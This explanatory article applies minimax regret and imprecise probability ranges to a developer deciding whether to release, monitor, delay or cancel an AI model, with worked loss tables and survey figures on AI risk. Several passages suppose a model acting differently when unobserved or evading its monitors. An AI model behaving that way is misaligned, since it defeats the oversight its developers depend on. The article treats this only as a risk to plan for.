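# Minimax regret and imprecise risk estimates in choosing AI safety interventions

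## The decision problem and the idea of regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between actions when nobody knows how likely their possible results are. The decision maker works out the most each action could fall short of the best alternative, then chooses the action for which this figure is smallest. The rule comes from the statistics and economics of the late 1940s and early 1950s, and economists still use it to study public decisions based on incomplete evidence.

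A company has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model and must decide what to do with it. Releasing the model might lead to a catastrophe. The company can lower that risk by monitoring how people use the model, by holding it back for further safety work, or by never releasing it. Each precaution means spending money, losing time or giving up benefits. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without it, and the company does not know that probability.

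Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes two similar choices. A doctor can either keep a patient at risk of illness under surveillance or treat aggressively, and a government can cut greenhouse gas emissions moderately or steeply. The stronger measure does more against the illness or the warming, but it brings side effects or higher costs. Manski argues that settling such a trade-off requires someone to quantify both sides, not just recognise them.

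### Actions, states and expected loss

An action is an option open to the decision maker, and the menu is the set of options being compared. A state of the world is one way the unknown facts could turn out. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define an action as a function from states to outcomes, so an action has one definite result in each state. Each result then gets a numerical score. Most economists use utility, where more is better. Safety decisions are easier to follow in losses, where less is better, and changing the sign converts one to the other.

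A decision maker has to list the possible states of the world before choosing an action. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory deals with known unknowns, so it cannot help with possibilities nobody listed. Given the list, their first step is to eliminate every dominated action, meaning one for which some other action does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, this step would eliminate a monitoring scheme that cost more than a rival scheme and removed no more risk in any state. Few people object to this step, but choosing among the remaining actions is harder.

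If everyone concerned accepts a single probability of catastrophe, the difficulty disappears. The expected loss of an action is

expected loss = cost of the action + (probability of catastrophe under it × loss from catastrophe),

and the developer takes the action for which this sum is lowest. People may have argued fiercely over the probability, but once they have agreed on it only arithmetic remains.

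The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates for any real model. A catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000 units and has probability *p* if the developer releases the model unchanged. Adding monitoring causes a loss of 5 units and halves that probability. Delaying the release for safety work causes a loss of 15 units and reduces the probability to 0.3*p*. Cancelling the model causes a loss of 35 units, mostly in forgone benefits, and eliminates the risk.

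| Action | Cost | Expected loss | At *p* = 0.1% | At *p* = 10% | Lowest expected loss when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 1,000*p* | 1 | 100 | below 1% |
| Add monitoring | 5 | 5 + 500*p* | 5.5 | 55 | between 1% and 5% |
| Delay for safety work | 15 | 15 + 300*p* | 15.3 | 45 | between 5% and 6.7% |
| Cancel | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | above 6.7% |

Suppose the developer's staff, its board and its outside advisers all put *p* at 2%. Releasing the model unchanged then has an expected loss of 20, monitoring 15, delay 21 and cancellation 35, so they add monitoring. If they had all put it at 8%, the expected losses would have been 80, 45, 39 and 35, and they would have cancelled.

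The boundaries in the last column come from comparing the cost of each further precaution with the expected loss it removes. Monitoring costs 5 and removes 500*p* of expected loss, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%. Delay costs 10 more than monitoring and removes a further 200*p*, so it is better than monitoring when *p* is above 5%. Cancellation costs another 20 and removes the last 300*p*, so it is better than delay only when *p* is above 20/300, or about 6.7%.

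The table simplifies the problem in two ways. First, it leaves out part of a complete description of the state, which would record both whether the unchanged model causes a catastrophe and whether monitoring or safety work would have prevented it. Calculating expected loss requires only the probability of catastrophe under each action. Second, the table measures every loss in one unit. The 1,000 for a catastrophe and the 35 for a cancelled model are partly value judgements, so better evidence about the model would not by itself settle them. Manski separates these questions in the same way for public policy: values determine what counts as a good result, circumstances determine which actions are feasible, and science determines what anyone knows about the consequences. In the example, only the consequences are uncertain.

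### A range of probabilities in place of one

Now suppose there is no agreement on *p*, and the developer can say only that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. A credal set is the set of probability distributions that a decision maker regards as acceptable descriptions of the risk. These distributions can each spread probability over many states, but where only two results matter, a single number describes each distribution, and the credal set can be an interval. Halpern and Leung give the example of a coin whose probability of heads may be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. The developer's credal set is the interval from 0.1% to 10%. Because we treat the effects of the precautions as known, each value of *p* also fixes the risk under the other actions, which runs from 0.05% to 5% with monitoring and from 0.03% to 3% after a delay.

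Treating such an interval as a credal set does not mean assuming that every value in it is equally likely. If the developer did spread its belief evenly over the interval, the average value of *p* would be 5.05%, and delay would narrowly beat monitoring, at 30.15 against 30.25 (lower is better). But someone who thinks about small risks in orders of magnitude might give the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Spreading belief evenly on that logarithmic scale lowers the average to about 2.15%, and monitoring then wins, at about 15.7 against 21.4 for delay. Both people could describe themselves as neutral, but their different assumptions lead them to choose different actions.

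Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that falls down a flight of stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client will not. The robot can carry on, go back for a new batch, or stop and count the damage. If the two possibilities are equally likely, counting has the highest expected utility, but only by one unit in a problem with stakes of up to 10,000. Assigning 51% to one broken cupcake makes carrying on the best choice, and assigning 51% to ten makes going back the best. They argue that having no idea which possibility is true is very different from believing that the two are equally likely, and a decision that depends on one percentage point of a made-up probability is hard to defend.

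Each of the developer's four actions is best for some value of *p* that the developer cannot rule out, so none is dominated and none can be eliminated on that ground. If the whole interval lay between 1% and 5%, the disagreement would not matter, because monitoring would be best throughout. But the interval extends beyond that range, so the developer needs a further rule. According to Dominitz and Manski, decision theory offers no uniquely correct rule, only reasonable ones. The common candidates they set out are to average over the states with a subjective probability distribution, to judge each action only by its worst outcome, or to minimise the largest regret.

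### Regret as Savage defined it

The last two candidates grew out of one dispute. In a 1950 book, the statistician Abraham Wald set out a general theory of statistical decisions for people who have no probabilities for the states. He proposed choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. Leonard Savage, reviewing the book in 1951, objected that considering only worst cases was too pessimistic and proposed a different measure. Halpern and Leung credit the resulting rule to both Savage and Niehans (1948), whose German article *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* is about how prices form when expectations are uncertain. German-speaking statisticians also call the rule the Niehans-Savage rule.

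Savage's measure compares an action with what was achievable in the same state:

regret of an action in a state = its loss in that state − the lowest loss that any action on the menu has in that state.

Regret is therefore never negative, and it is zero for the best action in each state. To apply the minimax regret rule, one finds each action's largest regret over all the states and chooses the action for which this is smallest, without using probabilities. Savage called the quantity "loss" and thought "regret" too emotional a word, partly because it suggests that the decision maker will eventually find out what the right choice was. "Regret" became the usual term, but it does not refer to anyone's feelings, and the definition applies even if the decision maker never learns which choice was right.

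Manski's patient can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. The patient will either develop the illness or not, and the doctor can monitor or treat them.

| Action | Loss if no illness develops | Regret | Loss if illness develops | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Aggressive treatment | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

A doctor who judges by the worst result treats the patient, because the worst result is 10 under treatment and 12 under surveillance. A doctor who minimises the largest regret chooses surveillance, because its largest regret is 2, against 8 for treatment. The two rules differ in how they count the second state, in which the illness develops. The patient then does badly whatever the doctor did, and only 2 of the 12 units come from the decision to wait. Regret counts only those 2, because no action could have prevented the other 10. Judging by the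 worst result counts all 12, and so ignores the 8 units of needless side effects that treatment inflicts on a patient who would have stayed well.

This argument for regret is not conclusive. Regret measures how much the choice mattered, not how bad the outcome is, so a gap of 2 counts the same whether it separates losses of 0 and 2 or losses of 10 and 12. A patient who could survive a loss of 10 but not one of 12 has good reason to treat these cases differently.

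Savage's second complaint about Wald's version, perhaps the more damaging one, is that it can make evidence worthless. Suppose the doctor has a free test that gives the right answer 99 times in 100, whether or not the illness is going to develop. If the illness is going to develop, a doctor who follows the test leaves one patient in a hundred untreated, and the average loss is 10.02, compared with 10 for treating everybody. The doctor who minimises the worst expected loss therefore ignores the test result, and would do the same with a test that erred once in a million. In terms of regret, following the test is far better than either fixed policy. Its regret is 0.02 if the illness develops and 0.08 if it does not, because one healthy patient in a hundred is treated unnecessarily.

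The two rules rank actions identically when the lowest achievable loss is the same in every state, because regret is then loss minus a constant. Wald regarded such problems as typical. In the developer's problem, however, the lowest achievable expected loss is 1 when *p* is 0.1% and 35 when *p* is 10%, so no available action can prevent much of the expected loss at the higher probability.

Savage's definition assigns no probabilities to states, whereas the developer has several conflicting ones. Savage's own defence of the rule partly closes this gap. He tentatively recommended it for groups, such as juries, whose members want the same things but hold different beliefs and have to act together. He thought individuals didn't need it, because they always have personal probabilities to act on. In a group, each member can work out how far the expected result of a proposed action falls short of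 that of the action they think best. The group then chooses the action whose largest shortfall, by any member's estimate, is smallest, so that nobody has to accept what looks to them like a serious mistake. In this version, the unknown is whose probability to use, and regret compares expected losses rather than outcomes. A developer whose advisers put *p* at 0.1%, 2% and 10% is in much the same position as the jury.

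## Why a developer may hold several risk distributions

Three advisers may put *p* at 0.1%, 2% and 10% because they judged the same evidence differently. It may also be that no amount of the kind of evidence they have can settle the number, or that they have different catastrophes in mind. These problems usually occur together but need different remedies. For instance, discussion may bring two forecasters' estimates closer, but it cannot supply missing data.

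### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely progress in AI is to one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread of the 1,321 answers to this wording. AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 respondents for analysis.

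For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave one forecast for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. An earlier project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group consisted of domain experts, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

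| Who answered | Outcome | Central answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 5% (median) | Middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% (median) | 26% gave at least 25%, over three wordings |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% (median) | – |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% (median) | – |
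| 22 forecasters, in two camps | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | – |

In the December 2024 figures, the upper quartile is about 25%, so a quarter of these researchers see a risk at least two and a half times the median. The 2026 medians measure how the typical expert's answer changes with the scenario, not how much experts disagree. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median is 0.08% if progress is slow and more than twelve times higher, at 1%, if it is rapid. The two camps of forecasters differ by a factor of more than 160, but the organisers chose them for their disagreement, so this gap shows how far apart informed people can be rather than a typical difference.

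*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher figures from current and former staff at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are not three estimates of the same quantity, because their periods and conditions differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a probability of avoiding extinction is uninformative without its period and assumptions, and that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction.

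The size of the event matters as much as the date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. A developer who used that figure for *p* but kept the loss at 1,000 units, which was meant for a far worse event, would greatly overstate its expected loss.

These questions concern the risk from all future AI, whereas *p* is the risk from releasing one model. If the total risk is 10%, *p* is 10% if this release carries all of it, but about 0.1% if a hundred similar releases share it equally. The surveys do not help the developer choose between these cases, so the interval for *p* would be wide even if all the experts agreed.

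Developers' own statements can be even harder to use. In system cards, the reports that accompany its models, Anthropic rated misalignment risk in July and September 2026 as "very low" and "low", neither of which specifies a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as 0% to 10%. A reader who took "very low" in that sense could place *p* anywhere in the developer's interval, which includes values where releasing the model unchanged is best and values where cancelling it is best.

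### What more data would not settle

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and the assumptions people are prepared to defend narrow it to a range rather than a single value. Unlike sampling error, the remaining uncertainty does not shrink as the sample grows.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the released model will meet only conditions like those in the developer's tests, and that the tests have shown it to be safe there. There is a 10% chance that it will meet conditions no test reproduced, such as a real opportunity to act unobserved. Call the probability of catastrophe in those conditions *q*. Then

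*p* = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × *q*.

The tests contain no information about *q*. If *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, *p* lies between 0% and 10%. If the developer assumes that *q* is at least 1%, the lower end rises to 0.1%, which gives the interval from the running example. More tests of the same kind, however many, would not narrow this interval. The developer would have to reproduce the missing conditions or make a stronger assumption.

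Assuming that untested conditions resemble tested ones makes both *q* and *p* zero. Statisticians make a similar assumption when they treat missing survey answers as similar to the ones they have. Dominitz and Manski object that such assumptions often lack support, and cite what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Manski calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", as when one adviser announces 0.1% and another announces 10%, and neither mentions *q*.

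The AI Impacts survey has a similar gap. About a tenth of the researchers replied, and 51% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. With no assumption about the other nine-tenths, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Dominitz and Manski recommend limiting how far non-respondents can differ from respondents instead of assuming they are the same. If the two groups' shares differ by at most 20 percentage points, the range narrows to between 33% and 69%. Inviting another 20,000 people who replied at the same rate would not narrow it further.

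### Different accounts of how things go wrong

Experts can also disagree about the mechanism. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. Destruction requires all four to fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed gets a probability of destruction of about 6%, while someone who gives each 10% gets about 66%.

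Two people can reach the same total probability for different reasons, and they should then want different precautions. Monitoring could be very valuable if the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes mostly from detecting and disabling dangerous systems, but monitoring one company's model does little if that chance comes mostly from a ban. A single range for *p* would hide this difference.

Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagreed in this way. Both groups thought faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society have less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. Early accidents would lower the later risk only if they led to such rules. A developer who finds both views plausible can keep a distribution from each in the credal set without deciding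 how much weight each deserves.

### Uncertainty about the precaution itself

In the running example, everyone agrees that monitoring halves the risk, but a real developer would have to estimate its effect. If *r* is the fraction of the risk that remains with monitoring, the expected loss with monitoring is 5 + 1,000*pr*. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2, then at *p* = 10% this loss lies between 35 and 125, compared with 100 for releasing the model unchanged. When *r* is above 1, monitoring increases the risk, perhaps because the company trusts its monitors and gives the model access it would otherwise have withheld.

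The credal set then has to contain pairs (*p*, *r*), but it should not automatically include every combination. A model that can evade its monitors is probably also more dangerous without them, so high values of *p* may go with high values of *r*. Ignoring that link could make monitoring look most effective in the cases where it fails.

Some philosophers think safety work could often backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, start from three assumptions: AI systems will eventually fail, a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before that happens. It follows that safety work can make things worse on balance. The argument also works if failure is not certain. If an early failure would do 100 units of harm and a later one 1,000, safety work that delays failure must also reduce its probability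 by more than 90% to be worthwhile.

The argument's weakest assumption is that safety work mostly postpones failure. Safety work may also teach people how to prevent or contain failures, and the extra time is useful in other ways. The argument also fails if the early failure would already be catastrophic, because there is then no less harmful failure to prefer. Still, a developer who cannot rule out that all three assumptions hold needs some distributions under which safety work backfires, and these should vary both the probability and the size of the loss.

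The decision whether to pause development raises a more practical version of the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead, leaving the world no safer and perhaps less safe. That may be right, but it depends on how rivals respond, and outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a company concludes that stopping would be dangerous as well as expensive. Other companies might instead follow its example and hold back, so a fair credal set would include distributions that reflect each response.

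### Why not settle on one number?

Many decision theorists think that a rational person should have one sharp probability for a claim, however vague the evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, supports this with a pair of bets on an uncertain claim. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. A person with a sharp probability always accepts at least one, since A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. But someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse both, because each is unfavourable at some probability in that range, and so miss the certain $5.

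Whether this happens depends on the decision rule. Someone who judges each bet by its worst expected result refuses both, because A could have an expected loss of $5 and B one of $7.50. Someone using minimax regret accepts both, even when considering them one at a time. The largest expected regret is $5 from taking A and $12.50 from refusing it; for B, the figures are $7.50 and $10. Minimax regret never leads to refusing both bets, whatever the interval, because it rules out A only when the interval's midpoint is above 60% and B only when it is below 40%. Elga's example is a problem for some uses of credal sets but not for this one, although other sequences of choices may cause problems.

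In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making*, Joyce (2010) argues that a sharp probability can be more precise than the evidence supports. A person with sharp probabilities may give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to one whose bias is entirely unknown. They can represent the difference by spreading belief over the second coin's possible biases, so that their estimate for that coin changes faster as they observe tosses. But if they must bet on a single toss, only the average matters, and they treat the two coins alike. Similarly, the developer's expected losses depend only on the average value of *p*. Dominitz and Manski add that there is often little credible basis for choosing the spread of belief that produces the average.

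A developer that adds monitoring behaves like one whose *p* is somewhere between 1% and 5%, and nothing in its behaviour picks out 2%. So although the developer must act, as defenders of sharp probabilities can point out, it acts as though it had a number only in a loose sense. A sharp probability would make the decision easier, but that is not evidence for any particular value.

### Are the estimates good enough to use at all?

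Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, object to the estimates themselves. There is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency and no tested theory from which to derive one. That leaves personal judgement, and skill at judging such rare events is hard to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, seems to accept part of this. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, although he thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable.

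Surveys give further grounds for doubt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that wording strongly affects the answers. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. It is hard to see how both dates could reflect a settled view. The survey team also suspects that the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

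Researchers' answers about extinction look steadier. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. He thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls. A developer would learn very little about the risk from the models' agreement.

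Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against basing policy on any one of these figures. Their argument is weaker as a case for ignoring probability, because the developer still has to choose. Releasing the model unchanged is the best action only when *p* is below 1%, and declining to estimate *p* does not put it below 1%. A credal set lets the developer account for the estimates' unreliability. But if the estimates carried no information, the set should run from 0% to 100%, and the developer would need some other reason to narrow it.

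### Drawing the edges

The simplest method is to accept every expert's answer. In the 2023 survey the answers ran from 0% to 100%, so the developer would exclude nothing. Dropping the most extreme 5% at each end leaves 0% to 70%, and dropping more would narrow the range further. But no fact about AI determines how much to drop, and a view held by few people can still be right. Counting every answer equally also gives too much influence to large groups of people who have read the same arguments.

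A better method is to derive the ends of the range from stated assumptions, as in the testing example. The lower end was 0.1% because the developer assumed that *q* was at least 1%. Someone who thinks 0.5% is more defensible would lower that end to 0.05%. Some arbitrariness remains, but people can now argue about what the model might do in untested conditions, which they can look for evidence on, instead of about the final figure.

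Whatever the method, a range with sharp endpoints implies more precision than the evidence supports. If the range includes *p* = 10%, it is hard to explain why it excludes 10.1%, since no available evidence could tell them apart. Critics can fairly say that the developer has replaced one arbitrary number with two. The best reply is that the two numbers only separate values the developer takes seriously from values it does not, without ranking those in between. Halpern and Leung soften the boundary by giving each distribution a weight, so that a doubtful one counts for less instead of dropping out, but then someone has to choose the weights.

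An action's maximum regret often occurs at one of the edges of the range, so a small shift in an edge can sometimes change the choice. A developer should therefore fix the edges and record its reasons before calculating which action minimises maximum regret, and should revise them only when it learns something about the risk. Otherwise a company that wants to release its model could keep adjusting the upper edge until the calculation favours release.

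## Which distribution maximises regret, and why it changes with the action

With a credal set running from 0.1% to 10%, the developer can calculate how costly each action might turn out to be as a mistake. The version of regret that Savage proposed for juries, which compares expected losses, applies directly to a credal set:

regret of an action under a distribution = its expected loss under that distribution − the lowest expected loss of any action on the menu under the same distribution.

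This quantity is ex ante regret. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, describe it as the regret from not knowing the true distribution. The comparison is with a better-informed developer who knows the value of *p* but still cannot tell whether the model will cause a catastrophe. If *p* is 3%, for instance, that developer adds monitoring and has an expected loss of 20. Delaying the release has an expected loss of 24, so its regret is 4. (Ex post regret uses a more demanding comparison, with someone who knows the state itself.)

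An action's maximum regret is the largest value this difference takes anywhere in the credal set. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, compares it to the largest bill policymakers might face if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision. Regret need not be measured in money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, measures it as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best rule for someone who knows the technology.

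### The four actions compared

Each regret is an action's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in the same column of the original table, which is 1 at *p* = 0.1% and 35 at *p* = 10%.

| Action | Regret at *p* = 0.1% | Regret at *p* = 10% | Maximum regret | Regret-maximising *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | 0 | 65 | 65 | 10% |
| Add monitoring | 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Delay for safety work | 14.3 | 10 | 14.3 | 0.1% |
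| Cancel | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0.1% |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret, so a developer who follows the rule delays the release. Delay is the best action over only about a sixth of the interval, but it is never far from the best. Releasing and cancelling are each best at one end of the interval and far from the best at the other.

The regret-maximising distribution differs between rows because it depends on how strict the action is. The developer most regrets a lax action, which saves money but leaves risk in place, if the risk is high, and most regrets a strict action, which spends money on protection, if the risk is low and the protection was unnecessary. For example, cancelling has an expected loss of 35 whatever the value of *p*, but its regret falls from 34 to 0 as *p* rises because the expected losses of the alternatives rise.

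Monitoring and delay can each be too cautious or too lax, depending on the risk. At 0.1%, monitoring has a regret of 4.5 units. At 10%, it does 20 units worse than cancelling, so its maximum regret is at the high end. Delay has a regret of 14.3 units at 0.1% and 10 at 10%, so its maximum is at the low end. Calling an action cautious or lax does not settle which end gives its maximum regret, so the developer has to calculate the regret at both.

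Fiechtner and Blanchet illustrate the same conflict with a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.10 and sells them at 2. Each unsold copy loses 0.10, and each missed sale forgoes 1.90. In a simplified version, demand will be between 80 and 120 copies. The seller regrets a small order most if demand is 120 and a large order most if it is 80. With an order of 118, the regret is 3.80 in both cases, and any other order increases one of them. Delay's two regrets do not match because the developer has only four actions to choose from and cannot make small adjustments, as the seller can by changing the order one copy at a time.

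Some people find it odd that the safest-looking distribution should count against a precaution. In the example, minimax regret rules out cancelling because cancelling has a regret of 34 if the model is almost harmless. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) objects more generally that minimising regret can mean giving up protection in the worst case to do better in favourable ones, which seems imprudent. The developer's delay does this, since at *p* = 10% it has an expected loss of 45, against 35 for cancelling. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether minimising regret leads to more or less caution depends on the payoffs. When missed sales cost a seller far more than unsold copies, greater uncertainty can justify larger orders, but when unsold copies cost far more, it makes the seller more careful. This answers the charge that regret is inherently optimistic, but not the earlier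 objection about losses too large to survive.

Testing every action against one agreed "worst-case scenario" would defeat the purpose of using regret. Under any single distribution, regret is expected loss minus a constant, so both measures rank the actions identically, and the decision depends on which scenario was chosen. A company that tested every action at 10% would cancel, and one that tested every action at 0.1% would release the model unchanged.

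### Why checking the ends is enough

The table uses only two values of *p*, although the developer also regards every value between them as possible. A plot of expected loss against *p* shows why the values in between cannot change the result. Each action is a straight line on this plot, and the lowest expected loss at each *p* forms a bent line that rises steeply at first, then more and more gently until it becomes flat at 35. An action's regret is the vertical gap between its line and the bent one.

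For monitoring, the gap shrinks from 4.5 to 0 as *p* rises from 0.1% to 1%, stays at 0 until 5%, and then widens to 20 at 10%. At 5.05%, the midpoint of the range, the gap is only 0.1, while the average of the gaps at the two ends is 12.25. Every action's regret is convex in *p*, meaning that between any two points on its graph, it never rises above the straight line joining them.

The proof is short. Write *L*(*a*, *P*) for the expected loss of action *a* under distribution *P*, and *R*(*a*, *P*) for its regret. Subtracting the lowest expected loss is the same as taking the largest difference between *a* and any action *b* on the menu:

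*R*(*a*, *P*) = max over *b* of [*L*(*a*, *P*) − *L*(*b*, *P*)].

Now let *Q* be a mixture that puts weight *t* on *P*₁ and 1 − *t* on *P*₂. Expected loss under *Q* is the average of the expected losses under *P*₁ and *P*₂, with the same weights. If *b* is the best action under *Q*, then

*R*(*a*, *Q*) = *t*[*L*(*a*, *P*₁) − *L*(*b*, *P*₁)] + (1 − *t*)[*L*(*a*, *P*₂) − *L*(*b*, *P*₂)]

≤ *t* *R*(*a*, *P*₁) + (1 − *t*) *R*(*a*, *P*₂).

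The inequality holds because *b* may not be the best action under *P*₁ or *P*₂, and comparing *a* with the best action instead cannot make the difference smaller. Someone facing the mixture has to choose one action for both distributions, whereas knowing which one is true would let them choose a different action for each.

An average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers in it, so a mixture never produces more regret than both of its components. The developer can therefore find each action's maximum regret by checking only the extreme points, which are the members of the credal set that are not mixtures of other members. For an interval, these are the two ends. *Quantum Information on Spectral Sets* (2017) states the convexity result in a much more abstract setting, and *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that an action's worst expected loss also occurs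 at an extreme point.

With a finite menu and a finite list of extreme points, the whole calculation takes four steps:

1. Calculate the expected loss of every action under every extreme point.
2. Under each extreme point, subtract the lowest of these losses from all of them.
3. Note the largest result for each action.
4. Choose the action for which that figure is smallest.

The list of extreme points can be short even when the credal set is complicated. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, give an example with five actions and three states, in which the third state has a probability of at most 30% and is no more likely than the first. Infinitely many distributions satisfy these conditions, but only four are extreme points, so twenty expected values, one for each action at each point, are enough to find the action with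 the smallest maximum regret. That action is not the best at any of the four points. A developer who kept only the actions that were best at some extreme point would have discarded it, as well as delay in the running example.

If the developer has stated conditions on the probabilities but does not know the extreme points, it can compare the actions in pairs. For each pair, it can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the distribution under which one action does worst relative to the other. Four actions require twelve such comparisons. Larger problems can be much harder. Fiechtner and Blanchet study sets containing every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data, with actions that can vary continuously. They prove that even calculating the maximum regret of one action is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

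Savage's original rule is a special case. If a doctor cannot rule out any probability of illness from 0% to 100%, the extreme points are the distribution where illness is impossible and the one where it is certain. For the patient in the earlier example, surveillance then has a maximum regret of 2 and treatment has a maximum regret of 8, as in Savage's state-by-state calculation.

The shortcut works for mixtures of distributions but can fail when the developer describes its uncertainty in other terms. Suppose the developer has to choose only between releasing the model unchanged and monitoring it, and that the fraction of the risk left by monitoring rises steadily from a fifth when *p* is 0.1% to all of it when *p* is 10%. Monitoring is worse than releasing at these two ends, by 4.2 and 5 units, but better by 15.2 units at *p* = 5.05%, where it leaves 60% of the risk. An even mixture of the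 two end distributions also has *p* = 5.05%, but there monitoring leaves about 99% of the risk. The middle case is therefore not a mixture of the ends, and the developer has to check it separately.

Convexity makes the extreme points of the credal set matter so much, but these may be the distributions the developer finds hardest to believe. Opocher reports a similar complaint about studies of policy choice, where the worst case is often an artificially simple distribution that is implausible in practice. He regards this as the drawback of making few assumptions. A developer can reduce the problem by including only extreme points it would defend individually.

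### Two actions and the midpoint

The result is simple when there are only two actions. Suppose the developer can either release the model unchanged or take one precaution, which costs *c* and removes a known fraction of the risk. Let *s* be the expected loss the precaution removes when *p* is 1, so it removes *sp* in general. The precaution breaks even when *sp* = *c*, so the break-even probability is *p*\* = *c*/*s*.

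If *p* is above *p*\*, releasing the model is a mistake with a regret of *s*(*p* − *p*\*), which is largest at the upper end of the interval. If *p* is below *p*\*, the precaution is a mistake with a regret of *s*(*p*\* − *p*), which is largest at the lower end. The precaution therefore has the smaller maximum regret when

*p*\* − *p*(low) < *p*(high) − *p*\*,

or, after rearranging, when [*p*(low) + *p*(high)]/2 > *p*\*. The developer should intervene if the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even probability, and may do either if the two are equal. If the whole interval lies on one side of *p*\*, one action is better throughout and comparing the midpoint gives the same answer.

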